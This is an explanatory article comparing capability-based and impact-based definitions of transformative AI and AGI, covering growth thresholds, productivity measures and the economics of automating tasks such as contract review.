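# Defining transformative AI by what it can do or by what it does to the economy

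## What are the two ways of defining transformative AI?

Transformative artificial intelligence (TAI) is AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, and people who work on AI policy and forecasting use it mostly to ask when such AI will arrive. They define its arrival in two ways. Under a capability definition, TAI has arrived when a system has shown that it can do specified things, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Under an impact definition, TAI has arrived when a specified economic change has happened, such as growth reaching a given rate, a given share of work being automated, or revenue reaching a given sum.

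The two definitions gave very different pictures of AI in 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had worked it out with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which software can check each step of an argument. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the statement and the proof were both correct. According to the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026), mathematicians using AI had by then settled hundreds of long-standing open problems since September.

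In October the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast world growth of 3.1% for 2026, down from 3.5% the year before, and US growth of 2.3%, as Business Standard reported in *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026). The IMF found that AI was supporting growth through spending, with investment in AI infrastructure offsetting the damage from an oil shock.

Two people who agree on every fact above can still disagree about whether transformative AI has arrived, if one uses a capability definition and the other an impact definition. The proof is no evidence of an economic transition (the Hindustan Times expected it to have no immediate applications), and the growth figures are very weak evidence of what Claude can do.

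### Where the term comes from

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term when he ran Open Philanthropy. He wanted a name for AI that would matter as much as the largest events in history, including AI that lacked many human abilities. His rough definition was AI that sets off a change at least on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since this left a great deal to judgement, he added a detailed definition with three alternatives, any one of which is enough:

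- AI systems "capable of fulfilling all the necessary functions of human scientists", without human help, in developing a technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems "capable of performing tasks" that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or over half of its wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology built around AI that becomes advanced enough to be "the most significant driver" of such a transition.

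The alternative about jobs is a capability test with a condition on price. A system can pass it without anyone losing a job or any firm buying anything. The alternative about surveillance and weapons is an impact test, because no technology can meet it until the transition is under way. The alternative about scientists mixes the two awkwardly. It depends partly on what systems are capable of, and Karnofsky remarked that systems able to do research unaided might in practice work alongside people. But it also requires a technology that "ultimately becomes widely credited" with the transition, so it might not be possible to tell whether the test was met until decades after the AI had done its work.

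Karnofsky wrote that neither definition strictly implies the other, but that anything meeting the detailed one would "quite likely" meet the rough one. The second claim is an economic prediction that once machines can do most paid work as cheaply as humans, a change on the scale of the industrial revolution will probably follow. Someone who doubts this prediction can accept every capability claim and still expect no transition for a long time. Karnofsky's forecast of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years used the detailed definition, so it rested partly on ability alone.

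Open Philanthropy later published a note because readers kept underestimating how large a change it meant. The note charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and these changed far more after the industrial revolution than they did because of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

A footnote to the same chart matters more for dating TAI. In it, Open Philanthropy saw a decent chance that AI developments would have more or less "locked in" the impact by the end of its forecast period, but did not necessarily expect the impact to have happened by then. In the same way, the industrial revolution's effects may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, when most of them were still to come. On this reading, TAI could exist for years while economic growth looked as it did in 2026. But it is nearly impossible to observe at the time whether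 an impact is locked in. It is hard to think of a figure that an observer in 1810 could have used to show that the industrial revolution's effects were guaranteed.

Later writers have used the term in different ways. The reference entry on the forum LessWrong says that TAI refers to effects on the world, whereas superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks) refer to specific capabilities. But it also quotes Karnofsky's three alternatives, one of which is the capability test about jobs. In *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) also found disagreement about how large the effects must be. Some people used the term for changes like those that electricity brought, others only for changes on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Switching to "AGI" doesn't help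 much. METR's *AGI*, a short brief from an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, lists some definitions based on ability and others based on economic effect, such as a sum of profit or a rate of GDP growth.

### The chain from demonstration to attribution

Several things have to happen after a system first does a piece of work before economists credit AI with making a country richer. The table lists them as seven links, with the definitions that test each one.

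| Link | What has to be true | Definitions that test it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated once | A system has done the task at least one time, with whatever help and budget it needed | Any capability definition |
| Reliable | The system does the task nearly every time, including on cases that nobody picked to suit it | Stricter capability definitions |
| Cheaper than a person | The whole cost, with checking and correcting, is below the cost of employing someone | Capability definitions with a cost clause |
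| Permitted and adopted | Laws, employers and customers let the system do the work, and organisations actually use it | Impact definitions that count automated work or AI revenue |
| Raising output | The economy produces more than it would have done without the system | Impact definitions based on growth or productivity |
| Recorded in statistics | Official figures include the extra output | The same growth and productivity definitions, wherever an official figure decides the matter |
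| Attributed to AI | Economists can show that AI, and not something else, caused the change | Impact definitions that name AI as the cause, including Karnofsky's rough one |

The Riemann proof is an extraordinary demonstration, but it belongs at the first link, and even there it does not meet Karnofsky's wording, "unaided", because Claude had help. *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, and that Claude then supplied key steps.

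Reliability is a separate matter, and it has been measured unusually cleanly in mathematics. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems the same budget of $300 per problem to work on 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. A system had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean without help. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, which is about two problems. The test is harsh because Bloom chose the problems from a pool of 652 for their interest and difficulty, and a low score on problems no human had solved is not evidence about routine work such as bookkeeping. The result does show why a list of solved problems, which leaves out the failures, is poor evidence of a success rate.

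Capability definitions stop at or before the third link. Impact definitions begin at the fourth and vary widely in how far they extend. A test based on AI revenue can be met as soon as customers pay, while Karnofsky's rough definition requires AI to cause an enormous change in output. A hybrid, the conditional definition, considers what a system would do to the economy if people used it wherever it was profitable. Applying it requires establishing the first three links by testing, assuming the fourth, and estimating the fifth with an economic model.

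The links are in logical order, but events need not follow that order. A firm may adopt an unreliable system and pay someone to check its work. More importantly for 2026, building AI adds to output before AI does much of anyone's job. A new data centre counts towards GDP in the quarter it is built, even if the machines inside never turn a profit. The IMF's upgrades that October largely reflected this kind of investment, and Business Standard noted that imported equipment would offset the boost in the United States.

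### The economic yardsticks

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of what a country produces in a year, and gross world product (GWP) is the equivalent for the whole world. "Real" growth leaves out price changes, so a country that sells the same goods as last year at prices 5% higher has zero real growth. American statisticians publish quarterly growth as an annual rate, which is how much output would grow if the quarter's pace lasted all year. The 4.3% they reported for the third quarter of 2026 therefore means that output rose by about 1.1% in those three months, as The Rio Times explained in *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). That growth was strong but well within the range of recent decades.

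Labour productivity is real output per hour worked. In the third quarter of 2026, output in American business outside farming rose 3.7% at an annual rate and hours rose 0.1%, according to ANI's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). If both start at 100, output rises to 103.7 and hours to 100.1. Dividing 103.7 by 100.1 gives 1.036, so productivity rose 3.6%. Quarterly figures vary a lot, and the gain over the full year was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

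Productivity can rise without GDP rising, for example when an office uses AI to do the same work in fewer hours and nobody fills the hours saved. GDP rises only when people or machines use the freed time to produce more.

Nor does higher output per hour have to come from a better way of working, because workers may simply have more equipment. Economists separate the two with total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain:

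TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × growth in capital) − (labour's share of income × growth in hours)

In the third quarter labour's share was 53%, which leaves 47% for capital. If the capital stock grew at 4%, a figure chosen only for illustration, TFP growth would be 3.7 − (0.47 × 4) − (0.53 × 0.1), or about 1.8%, and roughly half of output growth would come from extra capital. The distinction between capital growth and TFP growth is troublesome for AI because the software comes with an enormous quantity of chips and buildings. Economists also calculate TFP by subtraction, so it includes whatever they have failed to measure properly.

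None of these measures identifies a cause. ANI reported that American productivity had grown 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, against 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. The faster growth began about three years before ChatGPT came out, so AI can hardly account for all of it.

### Why forecasters want a test that someone can rule on

Resolution is the ruling on whether a forecasting question came out yes or no, under rules the question's writer fixed in advance. Without it, nobody can score a forecast or learn whose forecasts deserve trust. Averaging forecasts also makes no sense if one person's "TAI by 2035" refers to a laboratory result and another's to the growth rate. Karnofsky meant his detailed definition to help a person decide "by their own judgment" whether TAI had come. That is reasonable for an organisation setting its own priorities, but two careful readers could apply the definition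 and disagree.

Good rules are hard to write, even for events that seem clear-cut. The Riemann hypothesis carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Lean community checked a Claude-assisted proof in a day, but in early December the institute had not decided whether to pay. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules dated from "a pre-AI era", as the International Business Times reported in *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof's correctness was hardly in doubt by then, but the rules had not settled how to treat a solver who had relied so heavily on a machine.

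Official statistics pose a different problem because they are revised after publication, so a usable question has to specify which estimate counts. A question written in the summer of 2026 might have been whether American growth in the third quarter would exceed 4% at an annual rate. The answer would have been no on the first estimate, 3.4%, and yes on the second, 4.3%, with a third estimate due on 23 December. The Rio Times attributed the upward revision in investment mainly to new figures for software prices. The estimate for the second quarter had also risen, from 1.5% to 2.2%, as the Financial Express reported in *US economy grows 2.2% in Q2, up sharply from earlier 1.5% estimate* (2026).

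The usual remedy is to use a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what people care about. A benchmark score can represent the ability to do a job, and GDP growth can represent the transformation of society. A proxy makes it simple to decide whether AI has met the definition, but it sometimes counts a transformation that didn't happen or misses one that did. Growth can rise sharply without any help from AI. The IMF expected the economies of the Middle East and Central Asia to shrink in 2026 because of war and then to grow 6.3% in 2027, according to the Associated Press, in *IMF Raises its Forecast for World Growth this Year* (2026). A regional growth threshold of 6% would count that recovery as a transformation. Conversely, a government could use AI to watch its whole population and hold on to power indefinitely. Karnofsky's alternative about surveillance might well cover such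 a case, but GDP might not change at all.

The purpose of a forecast determines which errors are tolerable. A finance ministry planning its tax receipts can use a growth test, because receipts depend on output regardless of what AI can do in a laboratory. The same test would fail an official worried about AI-designed weapons, because a single working demonstration may already be the event to prepare for.

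## Which tests and thresholds have been proposed?

The proposed tests range from an AI matching an ordinary adult on a set of mental tasks to the world economy doubling in a year. Much of that range comes from small differences in wording, especially about whether the AI's price matters and whether the test requires that anyone actually use it.

### Tests of what a system can do

The best-known capability definition is in OpenAI's charter, which METR dates to April 2018. There, AGI means "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at most work with economic value. In 2026 the company published new principles that put less weight on AGI, according to Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

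The charter's wording is hard to apply because "most" could mean most kinds of task, most hours worked or most wages paid. "Work" could include plumbing and nursing, or only what people do at a computer. The charter also sets no condition on price, so a system that outperformed accountants but cost ten times as much would still count. Karnofsky's test about jobs would exclude that system because he required it to cost roughly as much as employing people.

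Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed OpenAI's definition and eight others in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). They noted that OpenAI had closed its robotics division in 2021, which suggests that the company did not have physical work in mind. They objected that some abilities that belong to intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear economic value. They also objected that a definition based on economic value seems to require somebody to deploy the system, since otherwise nobody gets the value.

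"Levels of AGI" grades systems on performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it does that well). An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and an "Expert" one at least the 90th. The two highest levels are "Exceptional" and "Superhuman", the latter for systems that outperform every skilled human. To count as a Competent AGI, a system must reach the Competent level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. From the Competent level upwards, systems are compared only with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing, for instance, is compared with that of literate, fluent adults.

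Morris and colleagues thought many older definitions of AGI best fitted the Competent level, but they matched OpenAI's definition to Exceptional, two levels higher. Two people who both forecast "AGI by 2030" may therefore be forecasting very different systems, even if both define AGI by its capabilities rather than its economic effects.

One of the principles behind the scheme is "Focus on Potential, not Deployment". They argued that showing a system can do the required tasks should be enough, because requiring deployment brings in non-technical obstacles such as law, social acceptance and safety concerns. For example, a system might read X-rays as well as a typical radiologist in a country where the law requires a human doctor to examine every scan. Under a definition that required deployment, the system could qualify after a change in the law, without any change to its software.

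This is a good reason to keep law out of a definition of ability, but a weaker reason to trust demonstrations, since a system can do well on tasks chosen for a test and badly on the same job in an ordinary office. Morris and colleagues tried to address this by asking for tasks that resemble what people value in real life, even when such tasks are awkward to score. In their 2023 paper, they set thresholds for each level but did not supply the tasks, and they acknowledged that assigning systems to levels unambiguously would need a standard benchmark.

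METR's working definition of AGI is AI that "automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level". Here, "automates" could mean either that the AI can do the work or that it is already doing it.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed testing whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Although its result is economic, the test belongs with the capability definitions because it requires one real trial but no wider adoption. Morris and colleagues liked its emphasis on long, practical tasks, but they pointed out that it is narrower than OpenAI's definition and that giving an AI profit as its only goal could be dangerous.

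### Scores against human cognition

Two more recent proposals test mental abilities directly instead of focusing on jobs. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. It uses ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed. These come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI.

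The total can mislead because a system with full marks on nine abilities and zero for storing new memories would score 90%, yet forget everything it learned on the job. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend publishing all ten scores. They also specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, which makes it harder for a company to train its model on the answers. But people grade the systems by hand and may reach different totals, so a forecasting question based on this score would have to name the grader.

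Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also use ten categories, though not the same ten. They include social cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking), and measure speed separately. A large sample of adults does the same tasks as the AI under the same conditions. Everyone in the sample should have at least finished secondary school, but it should otherwise be representative of the population. A system's result for each category is the share of these people it beats. Burnell and colleagues, then all at Google DeepMind, also want the tasks to be kept private and an independent party to check the tasks and results.

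Burnell and colleagues did not set a pass mark for AGI. A system above the median in all ten categories has matched at least half the sample, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten has matched almost everyone in it. Even then, they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions. They compare systems with adults who finished secondary school, while *Levels of AGI* would compare a system's mathematics with that of adults who use mathematics at work. The median of the first group is much easier to beat at mathematics.

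Neither team presents its scores as an economic forecast. Hendrycks and colleagues say their measure is not "a direct predictor of automation or economic diffusion". They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for AI that "performs almost all tasks more effectively and affordably" than people, including physical tasks. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing systems in real workflows if the aim is to predict economic effects.

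The choice among these definitions can settle a dispute without new evidence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used sources from 2024 and 2025 to check the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Of the several families of definition it considered, only those based on task performance supported the claim. The claim failed under definitions based on levels of capability, psychological testing and how efficiently a system learns. The economic definitions left it undecided without evidence that AI was replacing labour. One person, Aguilera Briones, chose and scored the definitions, so the result illustrates the problem but does not measure how common it is.

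### Tests of what would happen if people used the AI

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote the most influential conditional definition in a 2020 draft report. She counted software as transformative if it would cause "a tenfold acceleration in the rate of growth of the world economy", assuming it is "used everywhere that it would be economically profitable to use it". The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo quotes the wording in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*.

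The figure of about 30% growth a year is based on a comparison with the industrial revolution. By Cotra's rough figures, gross world product grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700 and by about 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold increase. If growth today is about 3% a year, another tenfold increase would bring it to about 30%.

Cotra's definition assumes that software is used wherever it would be profitable, so software can meet the definition on the day it becomes available, even if firms take ten years to install it. Cost still matters, because nobody would profit from using a system that did every job at ten times the wage. But it is unclear whether illegal uses count as profitable, or how long firms have to reorganise before anyone measures growth. (Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, later addressed part of this by asking which tasks AI could "readily perform".) Economists would also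 have to model the growth rate, since nobody can observe this hypothetical full adoption. Kokotajlo distrusts GDP as a guide to when AI becomes dangerous, but he thought Cotra's definition was much better than waiting for world output to double in a year.

The assumption is easy to lose when summarizing Cotra's definition. In Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, Davidson wrote that Cotra used TAI to mean AI that drives gross world product to grow at about 20–30% a year. He may have intended only a summary, but his wording, read literally, defines TAI by its impact. Software that met Cotra's definition immediately might not meet Davidson's for many years.

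In September 2026, the economists Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka published a conditional definition of TAI that includes no growth rate. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* describes TAI as a set of algorithms that lets unaided machines "perform every economically valuable task better than humans" and thus, "if implemented, fully automate human labor". "Every" is a far stricter requirement than OpenAI's "most". The definition is looser than Cotra's on price, because a machine can do a task better than a person and still be too expensive to use.

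They also express the idea as an equation. Let H be human cognitive work and AI the cognitive work that machines do. The total cognitive input S is then:

S = (βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω)^(1/ω)

Here β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on human work, and ω describes how easily one kind of work replaces the other. Suppose β is 0.5 and H is 1. If ω is −1, S cannot rise above 2 no matter how much AI there is, because human work limits it. If ω is 1, a million units of AI give an S of about 500,000, and the economy would barely change if people stopped working. Growiec and colleagues treat a negative ω as a world where AI is still a tool and a positive ω as a world with TAI.

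Their model does not imply any particular growth rate once TAI exists, because cognitive work still needs physical capital such as chips, robots and factories, and the supply of these limits output. They also treat Karnofsky's rough definition, AI that "precipitates a transition", as equivalent to their own. The two definitions differ, because AI that nobody has implemented could meet theirs but could not have set off a transition.

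### Tests of what has already happened

In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) count AI as transformative if it brings about sustained growth in total factor productivity (TFP) at 3 to 5 times the historical average. Since TFP leaves out the contribution of extra capital, a boom in building data centres would not meet this threshold by itself. In an earlier draft, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, they listed many possible indicators and doubted that any single value of one would mark a sharp boundary.

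The newer threshold is easier to test, but the historical average depends on which country and years are used. If total factor productivity grew by 0.7% a year in one period and 1.3% in another (invented figures), three times the average would be 2.1% or 3.9%, depending on the period chosen. A question writer would also have to decide how many years count as "sustained".

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, proposed a simpler test in February 2025. METR lists it as world GDP growth of 10%, among the definitions of AGI based on economic effect. As listed, the test does not require the growth to last for a minimum time or to be caused by AI. Other tests of economic impact measure profits or the share of jobs automated.

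In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test for a "slow takeoff", in which AI's influence on the world grows over years rather than suddenly. According to AI Impacts, a research group that quotes him, world output must double over "a complete 4 year interval" before the first one-year doubling. He also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year one. The test measures how the transition unfolds, although some people treat the one-year doubling by itself as the arrival of TAI.

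In Kokotajlo's paraphrase, the four-year doubling must end before the one-year doubling starts. If the two periods could overlap, the test would be almost impossible to fail, because any four years of growth that included the one-year doubling would also count as a four-year doubling.

Christiano's test can still give a strange answer. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes how a small AI sector can grow for a long time before it noticeably affects total output. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI starts at 0.02% of world output and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3%. World output then grows by about 3% in the first year, 5% in the second, 20% in the third and 142% in the fourth. It rises by only about a third over the four years before that last jump, so by Christiano's test this is not a slow takeoff, even though the AI sector grows at a constant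 rate.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone proposed two terms to end the disagreement about scale. They kept "transformative AI" for changes like those that followed electricity or the internal combustion engine, and introduced "radically transformative AI" for changes on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky uses "transformative AI" for what they call "radically transformative AI". The two terms prevent much confusion, but neither has a growth rate or other numerical threshold, so two forecasters could still disagree about which level the world had reached.

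### The growth thresholds on one scale

Doubling times make the growth tests comparable. If output grows at a rate g each year, then after T years it is (1 + g)^T times its starting level. Setting this equal to 2 and solving for T gives:

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

World output would double in almost 23 years at the 3.1% growth that the IMF forecast for 2026. It would double in about 7.3 years at Nadella's 10%, and in about 2.6 years at 30%, Cotra's tenfold acceleration.

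Christiano's doublings convert to annual growth rates by the same formula. Output that doubles in four years grows by 2^(1/4) − 1, or about 19% a year, and output that doubles in one year grows by 100%. His eight-year doubling requires growth of about 9% a year, close to Nadella's threshold. Davidson's range of 20–30% starts just above the rate for a four-year doubling.

The threshold of Brynjolfsson and colleagues needs one more step, because TFP growth is only a part of output growth. Take 1% a year as a round figure for past TFP growth, so that 3 to 5 times the average is 3% to 5%. Suppose also that working hours stay the same, that capital grows as fast as output, and that capital receives 47% of income, as in American business in the third quarter of 2026. Then:

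output growth = TFP growth + 0.47 × output growth

output growth = TFP growth / 0.53

TFP growth of 3% gives output growth of about 5.7%, and 5% gives about 9.4%. Such growth would be extraordinary for a rich country, but even the higher figure is less than a third of 30%. Output growth of 30% would need TFP growth of around 16% a year, 16 times the assumed average.

The gap narrows if AI reduces labour's share of income. Growiec and colleagues expect that share to fall steeply once TAI exists. If it fell from 53% to 20% and capital still grew as fast as output, TFP growth of 5% would correspond to output growth of 25%. The threshold of Brynjolfsson and colleagues is therefore far easier to meet in an economy like today's, but not necessarily in one where machines do most of the work.

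Output can also grow quickly without much growth in TFP. If capital grew by 19% a year and TFP by only 1%, output would grow by about 10%. Such an investment boom would pass Nadella's test but fail the productivity test, at least while the funding lasted.

The table compares the main definitions. Its growth rates for Cotra and for Brynjolfsson and colleagues depend on the assumptions above.

| Definition | What has to be true | Does anyone have to use the AI? | Output growth and doubling time | What a question writer must still settle |
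|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, OpenAI, 2018 | AI outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | No | None | Which work counts, and at what price |
| Competent AGI, Morris and colleagues, 2023 | AI reaches the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | No | None | Which tasks to test |
| AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | AI scores 100% across ten cognitive abilities | No | None | Who grades the system |
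| Cognitive profile, Burnell and colleagues, 2026 | No pass mark; AI gets a percentile in each of ten categories | No | None | Where to set the pass mark |
| TAI, Cotra, 2020 | World growth would be ten times faster | No, the definition assumes use wherever it pays | About 30%; 2.6 years | Which economic model to use |
| TAI, Growiec and colleagues, 2026 | AI does every valuable task better than humans and could replace all labour | No, full automation follows "if implemented" | None | Whether price matters |
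| TAI, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2025 | TFP growth stays at 3 to 5 times its historical average | Yes | About 6–9%; 8–13 years | Which average, and for how long |
| AGI, Nadella, 2025 | World GDP grows by 10% | Yes | 10%; 7.3 years | How long growth must last, and whether AI must be the cause |
| Slow takeoff, Christiano, 2018 | World output doubles in four years before it first doubles in one | Yes | About 19%, then 100%; 4 years, then 1 year | Whether AI must be the cause |
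| TAI, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019 | Society changes as much as it did with electricity | Yes | None | How to measure the change |
| Radically transformative AI, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019 | Society changes as much as it did in the agricultural or industrial revolution | Yes | None | How to measure the change |

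## When does work count as automatable rather than automated?

"AI can automate 40% of legal work" could mean that a system has done such work once, that it does the work reliably, that it does the work for less than a person costs, or that it is doing the work now. Only the last meaning describes deployed automation. The other three describe technically feasible automation, and only the third includes a condition on cost.

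### One task under all four claims

Contract review can be automatable but far from fully automated. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a task from its instances. Reviewing contracts is a task, and reviewing one contract is an instance of it. A company may use AI for some instances and lawyers for the rest.

Suppose a company reviews 10,000 supplier contracts a year (all numbers in this example are invented). Each review takes a lawyer two hours at $60 an hour, so it costs $120. At a sales presentation, an AI system finds every risky clause in one contract. AI can now review contracts in the sense that a system has done it once.

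The company then tries the system on 500 contracts picked at random from its files, and its lawyers would accept 80% of the reviews without changes. That rate may be good enough for routine orders but far too low for a merger. The lawyers also can't tell which reviews need changes without reading them.

Computing costs $3 a contract, including repeated attempts. A lawyer spends half an hour checking each review, which costs $30, and redoes the bad fifth from scratch, which adds $24 on average. The total is $57, so the system saves $63 a contract. Connecting it to the company's records costs $300,000, which savings of $630,000 a year would repay in about six months. A smaller company with 1,000 contracts a year would wait almost five years, which makes the same system a doubtful investment there.

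A year later the large company uses the system on only 2,500 contracts, because some managers prefer the old way and some suppliers object. Lawyers still spend an average of 0.9 hours on each of those contracts, so AI has replaced 2,750 of the 20,000 hours that contract review used to take.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Result in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| A system has done it | One success | The whole task counts as automatable |
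| A system does it reliably | A random sample of real cases | 80% of contracts |
| A system does it for less than a person | The full cost, with integration, checking and correction | 55% of lawyers' hours, if the large company used it on every contract |
| A system is doing it now | Company records | 25% of contracts, or 14% of lawyers' hours |

Someone could therefore defend the claim that AI automates 100%, 80%, 55%, 25% or 14% of this company's contract review.

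### Why checking can matter more than computing

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) puts the comparison of costs into a formula. Take a piece of work that a person does in one hour, at wage w. With AI, the cost of one acceptable result is:

cost with AI = (p × k / γ) + (w × v)

Here k is the computing that the task requires, including retries, p is the price of computing, and γ is how efficiently the AI uses it. The hours that people spend on review and correction are v. A firm uses AI when this cost is no higher than w, which means when:

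p × k / γ ≤ (1 − v) × w

If v is 1 or more, checking takes at least as long as doing the work, and AI saves no money even when computing is free. In the contract example v is 0.45, because lawyers spend 0.9 hours on a job that used to take two. Leaving aside the cost of integration, AI would save money until computing cost $66 a contract, 22 times the assumed price. Halving the price of computing would save $1.50 a contract, whereas halving the lawyers' remaining work would save $27.

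Published comparisons often leave out the cost of checking the work. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), human workers charged an average of $24.79 a task, while AI agents built on two models cost $0.94 and $2.39. That is a saving of over 90%, but it counts only the cost of running the agents and depends on their work being of acceptable quality. If a person paid at the same rate as the human workers spent a tenth of the original time checking each result, the check would cost about $2.48, more than running either agent.

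*Artificial Effort* (2026) also found low costs and imperfect results with newer models. The two most accurate systems got 82.5% of answers right at an average cost below $0.25 a task, and a smaller model got 78% right for $0.03. At these prices, wrong answers are a bigger obstacle than computing costs.

The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) examined companies that pay for Claude according to how much text it processes. They used it more for expensive tasks than for cheap ones. Typical computing and mathematical tasks cost over 50% more than sales tasks and still dominated usage. This suggests that the price of running the model did not determine which tasks these companies chose. The data cover only companies that had already decided to pay, so they reveal little about work for which AI was too expensive to try.

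The cost of checking is also harder to reduce. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that computing becomes abundant while verification depends on the scarce time of experienced people. The paper counts the time an error goes undetected as part of the cost, since somebody is liable for the error throughout. A missed contract clause may come to light only in a lawsuit years later, and faster chips do not shorten that wait.

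### Whether automating a feasible task would pay

Economists have studied this question closely for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2024 study by Svanberg and colleagues and treats automation as a matter of degree. In its model, a firm chooses how accurate a system to pay for, and people do the remaining work.

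They identified 420 tasks with a visual component in 263 American occupations and surveyed 3,778 experts about how accurate a system must be for each task. They estimated the cost of accuracy from experiments in which they trained existing models further. Good accuracy was fairly cheap, but near-perfect accuracy could cost many times more. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system with 90% accuracy costs $100,000 and saves $400,000 in wages, and that reaching 99.5% costs another $1 million and saves another $80,000. The firm will stop at 90% and keep some of its staff, even though full automation is technically possible.

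Li and colleagues estimated that firms developing their own systems would find it worthwhile to automate about 11% of pay for vision-related tasks, mostly through partial automation. The share rises sharply if one supplier builds a system and every firm with the same task shares the cost. The 11% therefore depends as much on who pays for development as on what the technology can do, and it covers only computer vision.

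Li and colleagues also expect partial automation to be the cheapest arrangement for many tasks in the long run. If they are right, a definition of transformative AI that requires machines to replace workers completely might not be met for a very long time, even if AI could do every task. Their prediction depends on the last few percentage points of accuracy staying expensive. It would be weaker if general-purpose systems became more accurate without special training for each task.

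### AI that could "readily perform" a task

Tom Davidson's measure is the most careful attempt to define feasible automation for a forecast. He wanted to estimate how quickly AI would go from doing a modest share of cognitive work to doing all of it. As he explains in his summary for Open Philanthropy, AI can "readily" perform a task if two conditions hold:

- Organisations would find it profitable to do the engineering and change their workflows so that the AI could do the task in practice.
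- They could finish those changes within a year if they made them a priority.

A system would not count if it could do a job only after a hospital had spent five years rebuilding its records. Cognitive tasks are defined to include everything that a person could do remotely or that the brain does, so they include a plumber's diagnosis of a leak but not turning the wrench.

To say that AI can perform 20% of tasks, one needs a way to compare writing an email with planning a factory. Davidson weights each task by the money people earned while doing it in 2020:

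weight of a task = pay earned while doing that task / all pay

Imagine an economy with only two workers. A lawyer earns $100,000 and spends 30% of her time reviewing contracts, and a clerk earns $40,000 and spends 10% of his time on it. Contract review then has a weight of ($30,000 + $4,000) / $140,000, or about 24%. Fixing the weights at their 2020 values keeps the scale steady, because pay for a task may shrink once machines do it. Davidson acknowledges that the economy keeps creating new tasks that a 2020 list leaves out.

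The measure covers the cost of adapting a workplace but mostly ignores the cost of running the AI. In his *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson estimated that enough computing power to match a human brain already cost about $10 an hour, so he expected AI to be cheaper than people as soon as it could do their work. But he added that heavy demand for chips might raise the price, and that the first system able to do a valuable task might be very expensive to run.

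He also distinguished performing tasks from automating them. An AI that could perform half of all cognitive tasks could automate almost none of them if the world had only enough chips to run one copy. "Could readily automate" therefore requires enough copies to replace everyone doing the work. His main forecast was for the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, and his median was three years.

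World output was about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it went to pay for labour, so the 20% starting point corresponds to about $10 trillion a year. Like Cotra's growth rate, this figure is based on the assumption that organisations use AI wherever it is profitable.

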